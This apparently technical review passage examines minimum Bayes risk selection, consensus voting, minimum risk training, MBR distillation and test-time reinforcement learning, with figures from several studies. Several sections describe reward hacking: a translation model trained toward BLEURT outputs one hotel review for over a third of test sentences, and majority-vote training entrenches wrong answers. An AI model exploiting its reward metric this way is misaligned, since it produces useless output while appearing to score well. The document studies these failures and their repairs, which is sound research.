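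The method protects a minority from answers they strongly dislike, but it can discard an answer that a minority particularly needs. An answer rated 6, 6, 6 and 10 has an average of 7, but with β = 1 the method values it at 6.3, so it ranks below an answer that everyone rates 6.5. Zou and colleagues leave for future work the problem of controlling the risk that particular groups face.

When human ratings are unavailable, the method rewords each answer several times and measures how much a reward model's score varies. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, but only 0.41 after controlling for the answer's reward and length. Selection based on it therefore lowers the variance of the reward model's scores, which is only a rough guide to whether people agree.

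### When most samples share a mistake

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent of the time. Majority voting, which is MBR with exact match as the utility, goes wrong when more than half of the n samples contain the wrong answer. For odd n, the probability of this is

Σ C(n, k) 0.6ᵏ 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k above n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples.

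| Samples | Chance that the vote is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 201 | 99.8% |

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the vote is right is at most exp(−0.02n), which approaches zero as the number of samples n grows. More samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which is wrong here.

The result is very different if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the model is still wrong 60 percent of the time, but its errors are divided equally among six different answers. The right answer is then four times as common as any other, and with 51 samples it wins more than 99 percent of the time.

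Disagreement among samples can reveal some errors, but not errors that all the samples share. Tomov and colleagues prove that when a question has one true answer, the samples' average distance from it is at least as large as their average distance from the answer with the lowest expected loss. Wide disagreement therefore means that many samples are far from the truth. Close agreement does not mean that they are near it, because the expected loss is zero even when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

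### Agreement across models

Resampling a model cannot remove its habitual errors, but a different model may not share them. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this on reasoning benchmarks by having Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and comparing two ways to select one. The first was a majority vote over the 12 solutions. The second had four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve the problem once, then picked the solution that most of their answers supported.

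In the table, the oracle picks a correct solution whenever the 12 include one. The last column gives the share of problems on which all four models agreed on a wrong answer, which Liu calls the shared-error floor. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Vote within one model | Agreement across models | Oracle | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
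| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 |

Liu also measured how often errors fell on the same problems. The correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Changing the model therefore reduced the correlation by less than a third, even across families.

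On AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off after about eight samples from one model and was 43.3 percent with 32. A vote among the four models, with one answer each, reached 70.0 percent. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and some of the models were better at them than others. When the individual models were matched for accuracy, using different models added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024 and changed accuracy by −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

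Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics, but it was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. The high figure for MMLU-Pro is partly due to its format, because models choosing among ten options can easily pick the same wrong one. On GPQA, the floor is six of 198 questions, and two of those were grading errors. In another case, the models gave an energy per mole and the reference gave it per gram. In a clearer shared mistake, on a question about a particle accelerator, all four models made the same assumption and calculated 2,500 revolutions, while the reference answer was 3,536.

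The floor is a share of all questions, so it understates how often agreement is misleading. The four models agreed on only about 26 of the GPQA questions, and six of those answers were wrong according to the benchmark's answer key, so unanimous answers were correct 77 percent of the time. The figure was 70 percent on MMLU-Pro and 99.5 percent on MATH-500.

The different models can also be versions of one network. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, learn a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set. They draw several sets of weights, generate outputs with each, and apply MBR to the combined outputs. With four sets and 50 outputs from each, comparing every pair takes 40,000 utility calculations. A version that compares outputs only within each set takes 10,000.

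Suppose three sets of weights give the same wrong answer 70, 40 and 25 percent of the time, and the right answer otherwise. A large vote using only the first set would be wrong, but one drawing equally on all three would be right, because the wrong answer would get only 45 percent of the samples on average. Daheim and colleagues report that averaging over sets of weights gave better outputs and fewer hallucinations, with larger gains when the networks' predictions differed more. They also found that expected utility helps decide when a system should decline to answer. As with ensembles of metrics, averaging does not remove an error that all the sets share.

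### Where consensus removes fabrications

Consensus should work well against invented details, because there are more ways to invent a detail than to get it right, but only if the selection rule counts differently worded correct answers as agreeing.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, convert each final answer into an embedding, average the embeddings and choose the answer nearest the average. With equal weights, this is the same as MBR with embedding similarity. In one physics example, six of ten samples gave the correct formula, but no two of the ten answers were written identically. A vote over exact strings therefore ended in a ten-way tie, while Radial Consensus Score chose a correct answer.

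With ten samples per question, the equal-weight version averaged 57.0 percent accuracy on a small Qwen model, compared with 51.6 percent for majority voting. On a small Llama model, it averaged 56.7 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for majority voting, but greedy decoding did better than both, at 58.3 percent. The benefit was only about 1 point for a larger commercial model from Cohere, which was tested on different benchmarks.

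Part of the gain probably comes from messy formatting. For the small Qwen model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.8 to 65.8 percent, even though its answers are numbers, so correct ones should match. In the physics example, several answers included stray text such as "Wait, let me double-check", which makes identical answers look different. Better extraction of the final answers might have helped voting almost as much.

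Nguyen and colleagues' theory considers a correct group and a wrong group of answers. With equal weights, the method selects an answer from the larger group, as voting does. They acknowledge that tight clusters of hallucinations can mislead the method and that it can overlook a correct answer that resembles few others.

In *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026) describe HUMBR, a method developed at Meta. Its utility is a weighted average of embedding similarity and word overlap, and it can decline to answer when the best candidate's average utility is too low. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, using four samples from each of two models. HUMBR's answers were both true and informative 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for greedy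 decoding and 76.5 percent when a language model picked the most consistent answer.

This is good evidence that consensus doesn't merely repeat popular errors, because the questions were chosen to provoke such errors. For most of them, the misconception was evidently not the most central answer among the eight samples. HUMBR also came close to the oracle's 81.5 percent, but the oracle chose the candidate whose characters best matched a reference answer, so it may have missed better ones.

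Meta then used HUMBR to draft explanations of legal requirements, with 16 samples from four models. In a blind comparison, legal experts preferred HUMBR's drafts 30 times and human lawyers' drafts 7 times. They also recorded the failures in each kind of draft.

| Result | Human drafts | HUMBR drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Contradicts the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Misses key sections | 28.0% | 0.8% |
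| Contains uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |

The large difference in missing sections is partly an artefact of showing the experts separate passages. Lawyers define a term once for a whole document, so some definitions appeared to be missing. The comparison with lawyers doesn't show how much consensus contributed, since single outputs from the same models might also have contradicted the source less often than the lawyers did.

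Uncited references were twice as common in HUMBR's drafts. They often involved numbers that a model had calculated from the text but the text did not state. Fang and colleagues consider this less serious than an omission, though they accept it is technically a hallucination. If several models habitually add such numbers, selecting by consensus would not tend to remove them.

### Whether different models' errors are independent

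Fang and colleagues also derive a limit on how often HUMBR will select a hallucination. They allow for correlation between samples from the same model but treat errors by different models as independent. We can check how much this independence assumption matters using Liu's measurements, although they come from other models and tasks.

Suppose four models each answer once and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.01 percent of questions, which is also the maximum failure rate Fang and colleagues set for their deployed system. If their errors have a correlation of 0.47, all four are wrong on 2.7 percent of questions by Liu's formula, about 270 times as many.

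Correlation also reduces the value of extra samples. For K models with M samples each, Fang and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent samples as KM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation within a model. With four samples from each of four models and Liu's figure of 0.68 for ρ, the 16 samples are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones. Adding a correlation of 0.47 between models reduces this to 1.8. With that correlation, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/0.47, or about 2.1, however many models and samples are added.

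These figures overstate how often consensus fails, because they count only whether models are wrong on the same question, and wrong answers must also agree to win a vote. Liu's formula allows for this with a factor s, the probability that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. If s is 0.5, the chance that all four models agree on a wrong answer falls from 2.7 to 0.17 percent, which is still 17 times the maximum that Fang and colleagues set. The true figure for legal texts could be higher or lower, and finding it would require experts to mark each model's errors separately on the same passages.

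## Experiments that train a model toward low-risk outputs

Selection leaves the model unchanged, so it requires sampling and scoring on every input. Training moves that computation to before deployment by changing the model's weights until it ordinarily produces low-risk outputs. Two procedures with similar names do this. Minimum risk training (MRT) lowers the expected loss of a model's outputs against human-written references. MBR distillation needs no such references because it trains a model on the outputs, often its own, that agreed best with other samples. A faulty utility function can harm both procedures, but only distillation can also train the model on its own mistakes.

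### The training objective

For an input x with a human reference r, MRT adjusts the weights θ to minimise

Σ p_θ(y | x) L(y, r)

where the sum runs over the outputs y that the model might produce. The formula resembles the Bayes risk, but the roles are reversed. MBR selection holds one candidate fixed and averages over possible references, while MRT holds the reference fixed and averages over the model's possible outputs.

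*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three translations whose losses are −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected loss of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lowers it to −0.83. There are too many possible translations to sum over, so Shen and colleagues use up to 100 samples per sentence. Each training step makes the outputs with below-average loss more probable and the others less probable.

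Training can reach outputs that selection cannot. Selecting from N samples can raise an output's probability at most N-fold, because the output has to appear in the batch first. If its original probability is one in a billion, drawing 1,000 samples raises it to one in a million at best. But if each stage of training doubles its probability, it reaches about one in a thousand after 20 stages and is common after 30. Its probability can rise before it appears in any batch, because the same weights produce every output and training on high-scoring outputs that contain its phrases makes it more likely too. Training can therefore lead to excellent outputs that the original model almost never produced, but it can also lead to outputs that exploit the utility function's worst errors.

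### Gains with human references

Shen and colleagues used BLEU as the loss and compared MRT with ordinary training, which maximises the probability of the human translation. BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-to-English test sets, but by only about 1.5 points for English to French and English to German. The researchers suggest that the Chinese-to-English gains were larger because Chinese differs from English more than French and German do, and because the Chinese test sets had four references per sentence instead of one.

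BLEU was both the training target and the main evaluation metric, but a small human comparison also favored MRT. Two evaluators each compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred the MRT translation to the other system's by 54 cases to 22, and the second by 53 to 25.

The choice of loss already mattered in Shen and colleagues' experiments. When they trained on TER, which counts the edits needed to repair a translation, TER fell from 60.85 to 53.83 on the validation set. BLEU hardly changed, but NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences, dropped from 8.26 to 6.02. Training on BLEU improved all three metrics.

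In speech recognition, the loss is the number of word errors, and engineers call the method minimum word error rate training. In *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017) applied it to voice searches, using networks already trained on about 15 million transcribed recordings. The word error rate fell from 8.1 to 7.5 percent for a network that processes speech in one direction and from 7.2 to 6.9 percent for one that processes it in both. Training and evaluation used the same measure, which is less of a problem here than in translation because word errors against a human transcript are very close to what the engineers want to reduce.

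Even so, lowering the expected loss did not always improve the final output. When Prabhavalkar and colleagues estimated the loss from random samples, training halved the expected number of word errors on held-out recordings, but the transcripts that beam search produced got worse. They suspect that random samples include improbable transcripts that beam search would never consider, so training focused on the wrong outputs. Estimating the loss from the four best beam search transcripts instead solved the problem. They also found it important to keep some of the ordinary training loss.

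Later surveys describe a modest benefit. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that the method improved accuracy for several types of network, but by less than in older hybrid systems, possibly because the newer networks had already learned from whole sentences. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) still lists the method as a way to reduce word errors by a statistically significant amount.

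MRT can also reduce hallucination, an error that people consider dangerous. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on medical texts and tested them on law, computing, the Koran and subtitles. In ordinary training, a model always predicts the next word after a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own words, which may be wrong. MRT avoids this mismatch, known as exposure bias, by training on complete outputs from the model.

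Two native German speakers checked 500 translations from each system on the unfamiliar texts. MRT reduced the share of hallucinations from 35 to 29 percent for one baseline and from 33 to 26 percent for a stronger one. The baseline translated a sentence meaning "We found him" as "Do not pass it", while the MRT system translated it as "We have found it". BLEU barely changed on the familiar medical texts, so testing only on those would not have shown the benefit.

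These results are among the most trustworthy for low-risk training, because the training loss was based on BLEU while people judged the hallucinations. BLEU gives a fluent but unrelated sentence a very low score, so the loss penalised the error the researchers wanted to remove.

### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

The outcome can be very different with a learned metric. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used MRT to look for faults in metrics, much as Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR selection. They trained translation models in the ordinary way, then continued training each one toward a single metric. For every sentence, they took 12 candidates from beam search and scored them against a human translation.

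The table gives percentage changes for English-to-German translation when the optimised metric was highest. BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and UniTE is a learned metric built on the same language model as COMET. A fall of more than 100 percent means the score became negative.

| Metric optimised | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
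| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | −3.0 | +13.4 |
| UniTE, with reference only | +19.1 | −31.7 | −11.5 | +2.7 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100.0 | −107.5 | −435.0 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100.0 | −176.8 | −574.4 |

Training toward BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15 percent, while BLEU fell from 28.4 to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced exactly the same clumsy German hotel review, which praised the location and staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. More than a third of the test set therefore received practically the same translation, regardless of the source sentence.

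Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because BLEURT gives it a high score against any reference. Most BLEURT scores lie between 0 and 1, and the review scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". This is an extreme case of the error a(y) from the theory of selection, the part of a metric's error that does not depend on the reference. The training references were human translations, so poor pseudo-references cannot explain the failure.

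Comparing the review with many samples would not have exposed it either. It scored highly against every pseudo-reference, so MBR might well have selected it from a batch of candidates. Freitag and colleagues had used BLEURT to select German translations that professional translators preferred to beam search output. This likely worked in part because the model's samples seldom included texts like the review. Training made such texts common, which removed that protection.

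### Causes and repairs

Yan and colleagues propose two causes. The English-German training data contained many similar hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the translation model to produce. BLEURT's training examples came partly from the same kind of data, which may have led it to score them too highly. For BARTScore, they blame the metric's design, which gives high scores to text that a language model can easily generate. One model trained on BARTScore filled its translations with the word "Mallorca" and exclamation marks. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by removing the hotel reviews and repeating the training.

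The collapse also depended on the target language. When a model was trained toward BLEURT, the other metrics dropped severely for translation from English into German and Chinese. For translation into English, COMET and UniTE rose and the rest stayed steady. A metric that is safe to train toward for one target language may therefore fail for another.

COMET and UniTE were more stable targets, and optimising one usually raised the score on the other. This agreement is weaker evidence of better translation than it looks, because both metrics use the same underlying language model. Yan and colleagues found that scores from metrics with a shared base tend to rise and fall together, and they warn that a fault common to all the metrics would go unnoticed. They did not count errors in numbers or names, which earlier tests found COMET penalises too little.

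Their first repair adds the ordinary training loss, which checks every token against the human translation:

λ · (MRT loss) + (1 − λ) · (token loss)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the model no longer collapsed. COMET and UniTE improved, and the metrics based on word matching stayed about the same. The hotel review lowers the BLEURT loss, but it raises the token loss because it makes the words of the human translation less probable.

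The other repair is to optimise an average of metrics. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore worked, as did combining BLEURT with COMET, which raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 percent. The hotel review scored high on BLEURT but very low on BERTScore and COMET, so its average was too low to make it a good target.

Both ensembles also restored variety. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the translations, which is highest when every source sentence gets a different translation. For the 3,003 sentences in the test set, the maximum is 11.55 bits. The human translations and both ensembles reached that value, while the model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58 bits, the same as choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. Entropy detects repeated translations, but it would not reveal wrong numbers in translations that all differ.

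Stopping early would have helped too. Before the collapse, training toward BLEURT had also raised COMET and UniTE, although BLEU and BERTScore had begun to fall. The version chosen for its best BLEURT score came after 5,750 training steps, when the model had already collapsed. When COMET was the target, its score peaked after 550 steps.

### Training on translations selected by MBR

MBR distillation usually starts with a single round of selection. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) sampled 256 translations of each sentence and kept the one that MBR selected with BLEURT as the utility. They trained a model with 375 million parameters on these selections so that it could produce similar translations with ordinary beam search. The teacher model, which supplied the samples, was either the model itself or PaLM 2, a larger Google language model that they had first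 trained on human translations.

Their main evaluation metric was a 2020 version of COMET. They acknowledge that it was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT and so may favour models optimised for BLEURT. The table also includes chrF, which doesn't use those ratings. All the results are for English-to-German translation.

| Model | BLEURT | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, beam search | 76.8 | 57.8 | 82.5 |
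| Original model, MBR decoding | 81.1 | 59.4 | 82.7 |
| Trained on its own beam search output | 76.1 | 57.1 | 82.8 |
| Trained on its own MBR choices, 30,000 sentences | 77.3 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Trained on its own MBR choices, 200,000 sentences | 77.8 | 59.9 | 83.5 |
| Trained on human translations, 30,000 sentences | 77.5 | 61.0 | 83.5 |
| Trained on PaLM 2's MBR choices, 200,000 sentences | 79.4 | 63.5 | 84.6 |

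Training the model for one round on its own MBR choices improved it, while training on its own beam search output did not. The gains also look less like overfitting to BLEURT than the gains from MBR decoding do. MBR decoding raised BLEURT by 4.3 points and COMET by 1.6, while training on 200,000 MBR choices raised BLEURT by 1.0 and COMET by 2.2, and also raised chrF. Perhaps the model learned what many selected translations had in common rather than the peculiarities that got each one selected.

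The quality of the teacher, the model that generated the samples, mattered more than the selection method. MBR choices from PaLM 2's samples were better training data than human translations, but 200,000 MBR choices from the model's own samples were worse than 30,000 human translations. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's samples were poor stand-ins for references. With the smaller model as teacher, data selected by quality estimation generally did at least as well as MBR data, and scoring it was 109 times faster.

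As an independent check, nine professional translators rated the original model and models trained on human translations and QE choices. The original model had an MQM score of 1.42, where lower is better. Training on human translations reduced the score to 1.18. Further training on QE choices reduced it to 1.10 when the choices came from the model's own outputs and to 1.09 when they came from PaLM 2's. These ratings support one careful round of distillation after training on human references, but the translators did not rate models trained on MBR choices.

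In *Chasing COMET*, Guttmann, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024) used the 2022 version of COMET as the utility for translating English medical texts to German, Czech to Ukrainian, and English to Hausa. They report significant improvements for every pair. They also used COMET to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep, so it influenced the result at three points.

They therefore added other metrics for evaluation, but COMETKiwi and UniTE are closely related to COMET, and BLEURT was also trained on human ratings. BLEU and chrF were the most independent. For Hausa, they also tried AfriCOMET, a version of COMET trained to evaluate African languages, as the utility. A metric that handles a language poorly is a particular risk in distillation because the trained model can learn from thousands of the metric's mistakes.

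### Learning from the best and the worst sample

A model can also learn from the samples that MBR ranks lowest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) applies this to a model that marks errors in translations. The model generates several sets of error marks for each translation, and MBR ranks the sets by how well each overlaps with the others. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked sets then become a training pair, and the cycle repeats without any human labels.

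Wu and colleagues used DPO in the same way for open-ended answers, with the Prometheus judge as the utility. The trained models' greedy answers generally matched, and sometimes beat, the original models' MBR answers. GPT-4o again evaluated the answers, so the result may reflect preferences it shares with Prometheus. Jinnai and colleagues chose the pairs with MBR-BoN, and the resulting models outperformed those trained on pairs chosen by best-of-N.

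Preference training could remove rare content more thoroughly than selection does. Suppose one of 30 answers to a medical question contains a necessary warning, and the utility rewards similarity. MBR selection would leave that answer out, but the model could still produce the warning in the next batch. If the answer ranks last and is used as the rejected half of a preference pair, training would make the model less likely to produce it. Training would discourage an invented warning in the same way.

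### Rewarding the majority answer

MBR selection is majority voting when the utility is exact match. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on this vote. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. These rewards are used to update the model's weights, and the updated model then generates answers for a new vote.

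In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested TTRL on four sets of mathematics problems, with 64 responses per vote. They scored the results against known correct answers, so the scoring was independent of the reward. The last two columns cover only MATH-500, the largest set. "Degraded" problems are those the model could initially solve but became less accurate on, and "learned" problems are those it could solve only after training.

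| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Degraded, MATH-500 | Learned, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Average accuracy rose substantially, but very little of the improvement came from problems the models had been unable to solve. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models learned to solve 0.7 percent of problems and got worse at 21.6 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens abilities the model already has, by making it give its usual answer more consistently.

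Training can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on many problems. Suppose a model answers 70 problems correctly 60 percent of the time and 30 others correctly 40 percent of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer to a problem when it errs. Its average accuracy is 54 percent. If training makes it always give its more common answer, accuracy rises to 100 percent on the 70 problems and falls to zero on the 30, for an average of 70 percent. A vote among many samples from the original model would also have reached about 70 percent, but that model could still produce correct answers to the other 30 problems.

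The Llama results need some caution because the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. That is hard to reconcile with a decline on more than half of the problems, unless many of the declines were small or the accuracy was measured at an earlier stage. The contrast with Qwen3-4B is clearer. That model declined little because its most common answer was already right for about three quarters of the problems.

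### How a wrong majority takes over

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most probable answer drives its probability toward 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 60 percent and the right one with 40. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the wrong answer's probability rises to 75 percent after one round, 86 after two and 98 after five. By then the model seems very confident, and a new vote would almost never select the right answer.

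As in ordinary voting, drawing more samples cannot correct the result when the model's most likely answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error from error caused by an unlucky sample, which more samples do reduce.

Wang and colleagues therefore address the unlucky samples by updating the model more cautiously on questions where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the strongest TTRL baseline in 24 of 30 model-benchmark combinations. They acknowledge that a wrong but decisive majority may look highly reliable, and that detecting one generally requires outside information.

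Lin and colleagues tracked the takeover during training using the flip rate, which measures how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one training step to the next. The flip rate was high early on, when several answers were still competing, and fell sharply as one became dominant. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1 percent of samples during the competitive phase and in 3.3 percent after the flip rate fell. Among problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer initially received about 58 percent of the votes but almost none by the final third of training.

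This loses useful diversity, because the discarded answers included correct ones. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a majority label discards information about every other answer, so the reward treats a correct minority answer the same as a nonsensical one.

Lin and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard, which reduces rewards while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and often skips problems where a contested answer has become dominant. It raised average accuracy further, to 29.2 percent for Llama, 45.5 for Qwen2.5 and 59.7 for Qwen3. For Llama, the share of degraded problems fell from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. Because the flip rate does not indicate whether the winning answer is correct, the method also slows learning on some problems where the right answer has won.

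*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the vote itself, weighting each answer by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps and dividing the samples into subgroups. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, this method scored 29.6 percent on Llama, slightly better than TTRL-Guard, and 59.5 percent on Qwen3, almost as good as TTRL-Guard. On Qwen2.5 it scored only 42.0 percent, just below ordinary TTRL. Confidence weighting can select a well-reasoned minority answer, but it cannot help when the model is most confident in a wrong answer.

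### One round and many rounds

A single round of distillation limits how much an output's probability can rise. If the trained model reproduced its training examples perfectly, choosing from 256 samples could raise that probability at most 256-fold, while two rounds could raise it as much as 65,536-fold. Repetition therefore removes much of the protection that a fixed pool provides, even before the utility's errors affect the quality of the next pool.

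Finkelstein and colleagues tried a second round of training on outputs chosen by quality estimation (QE). COMET rose from 57.8 to 59.6 after the first round, then fell to 58.1 after the second. A version of MetricX closely related to the utility also fell, from 81.25 to 80.48, so the decline is not clear evidence that the model was exploiting its utility. Both rounds used the same 30,000 source sentences, so ordinary overfitting to a small dataset is another possible cause.

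Applying selection again after training gave better evidence of overfitting to the utility. For the model trained on 30,000 of its own MBR choices, beam search had a COMET score of 58.0. Using MBR with BLEURT a second time lowered the score to 55.2, but selecting from the same model's samples with the QE metric raised it to 60.0. The samples therefore included better translations, but MBR with BLEURT did not select them. MBR did worse than beam search for every model trained on MBR choices, though the gap was smaller after training on more data.

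Guttmann and colleagues designed their procedure to account for this risk. After each round, they generated new MBR choices with the latest model and continued until metrics other than COMET began to fall. For the medical translations, they stopped when the model improved only on medical text and got worse on general text. The rule limits damage that shows up in the other metrics, but metrics related to COMET may keep rising as long as they share its errors.

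The strongest evidence that errors compound comes from the problem-by-problem records of TTRL. Lin and colleagues measured the decline in the correct answers' share of the vote and found that degraded problems rarely recovered. Each update made the dominant answer more common in the samples that supplied the next label. The hotel reviews had a different cause, because the human references never changed. The model moved further toward a text that BLEURT had scored too highly from the start.

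A more direct test of compounding would train two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on fixed labels from the first vote and the other on labels from a new vote after every update. If only the second copy lost correct answers that had initially won the vote, the cause would be the repeated voting, not the amount of training.
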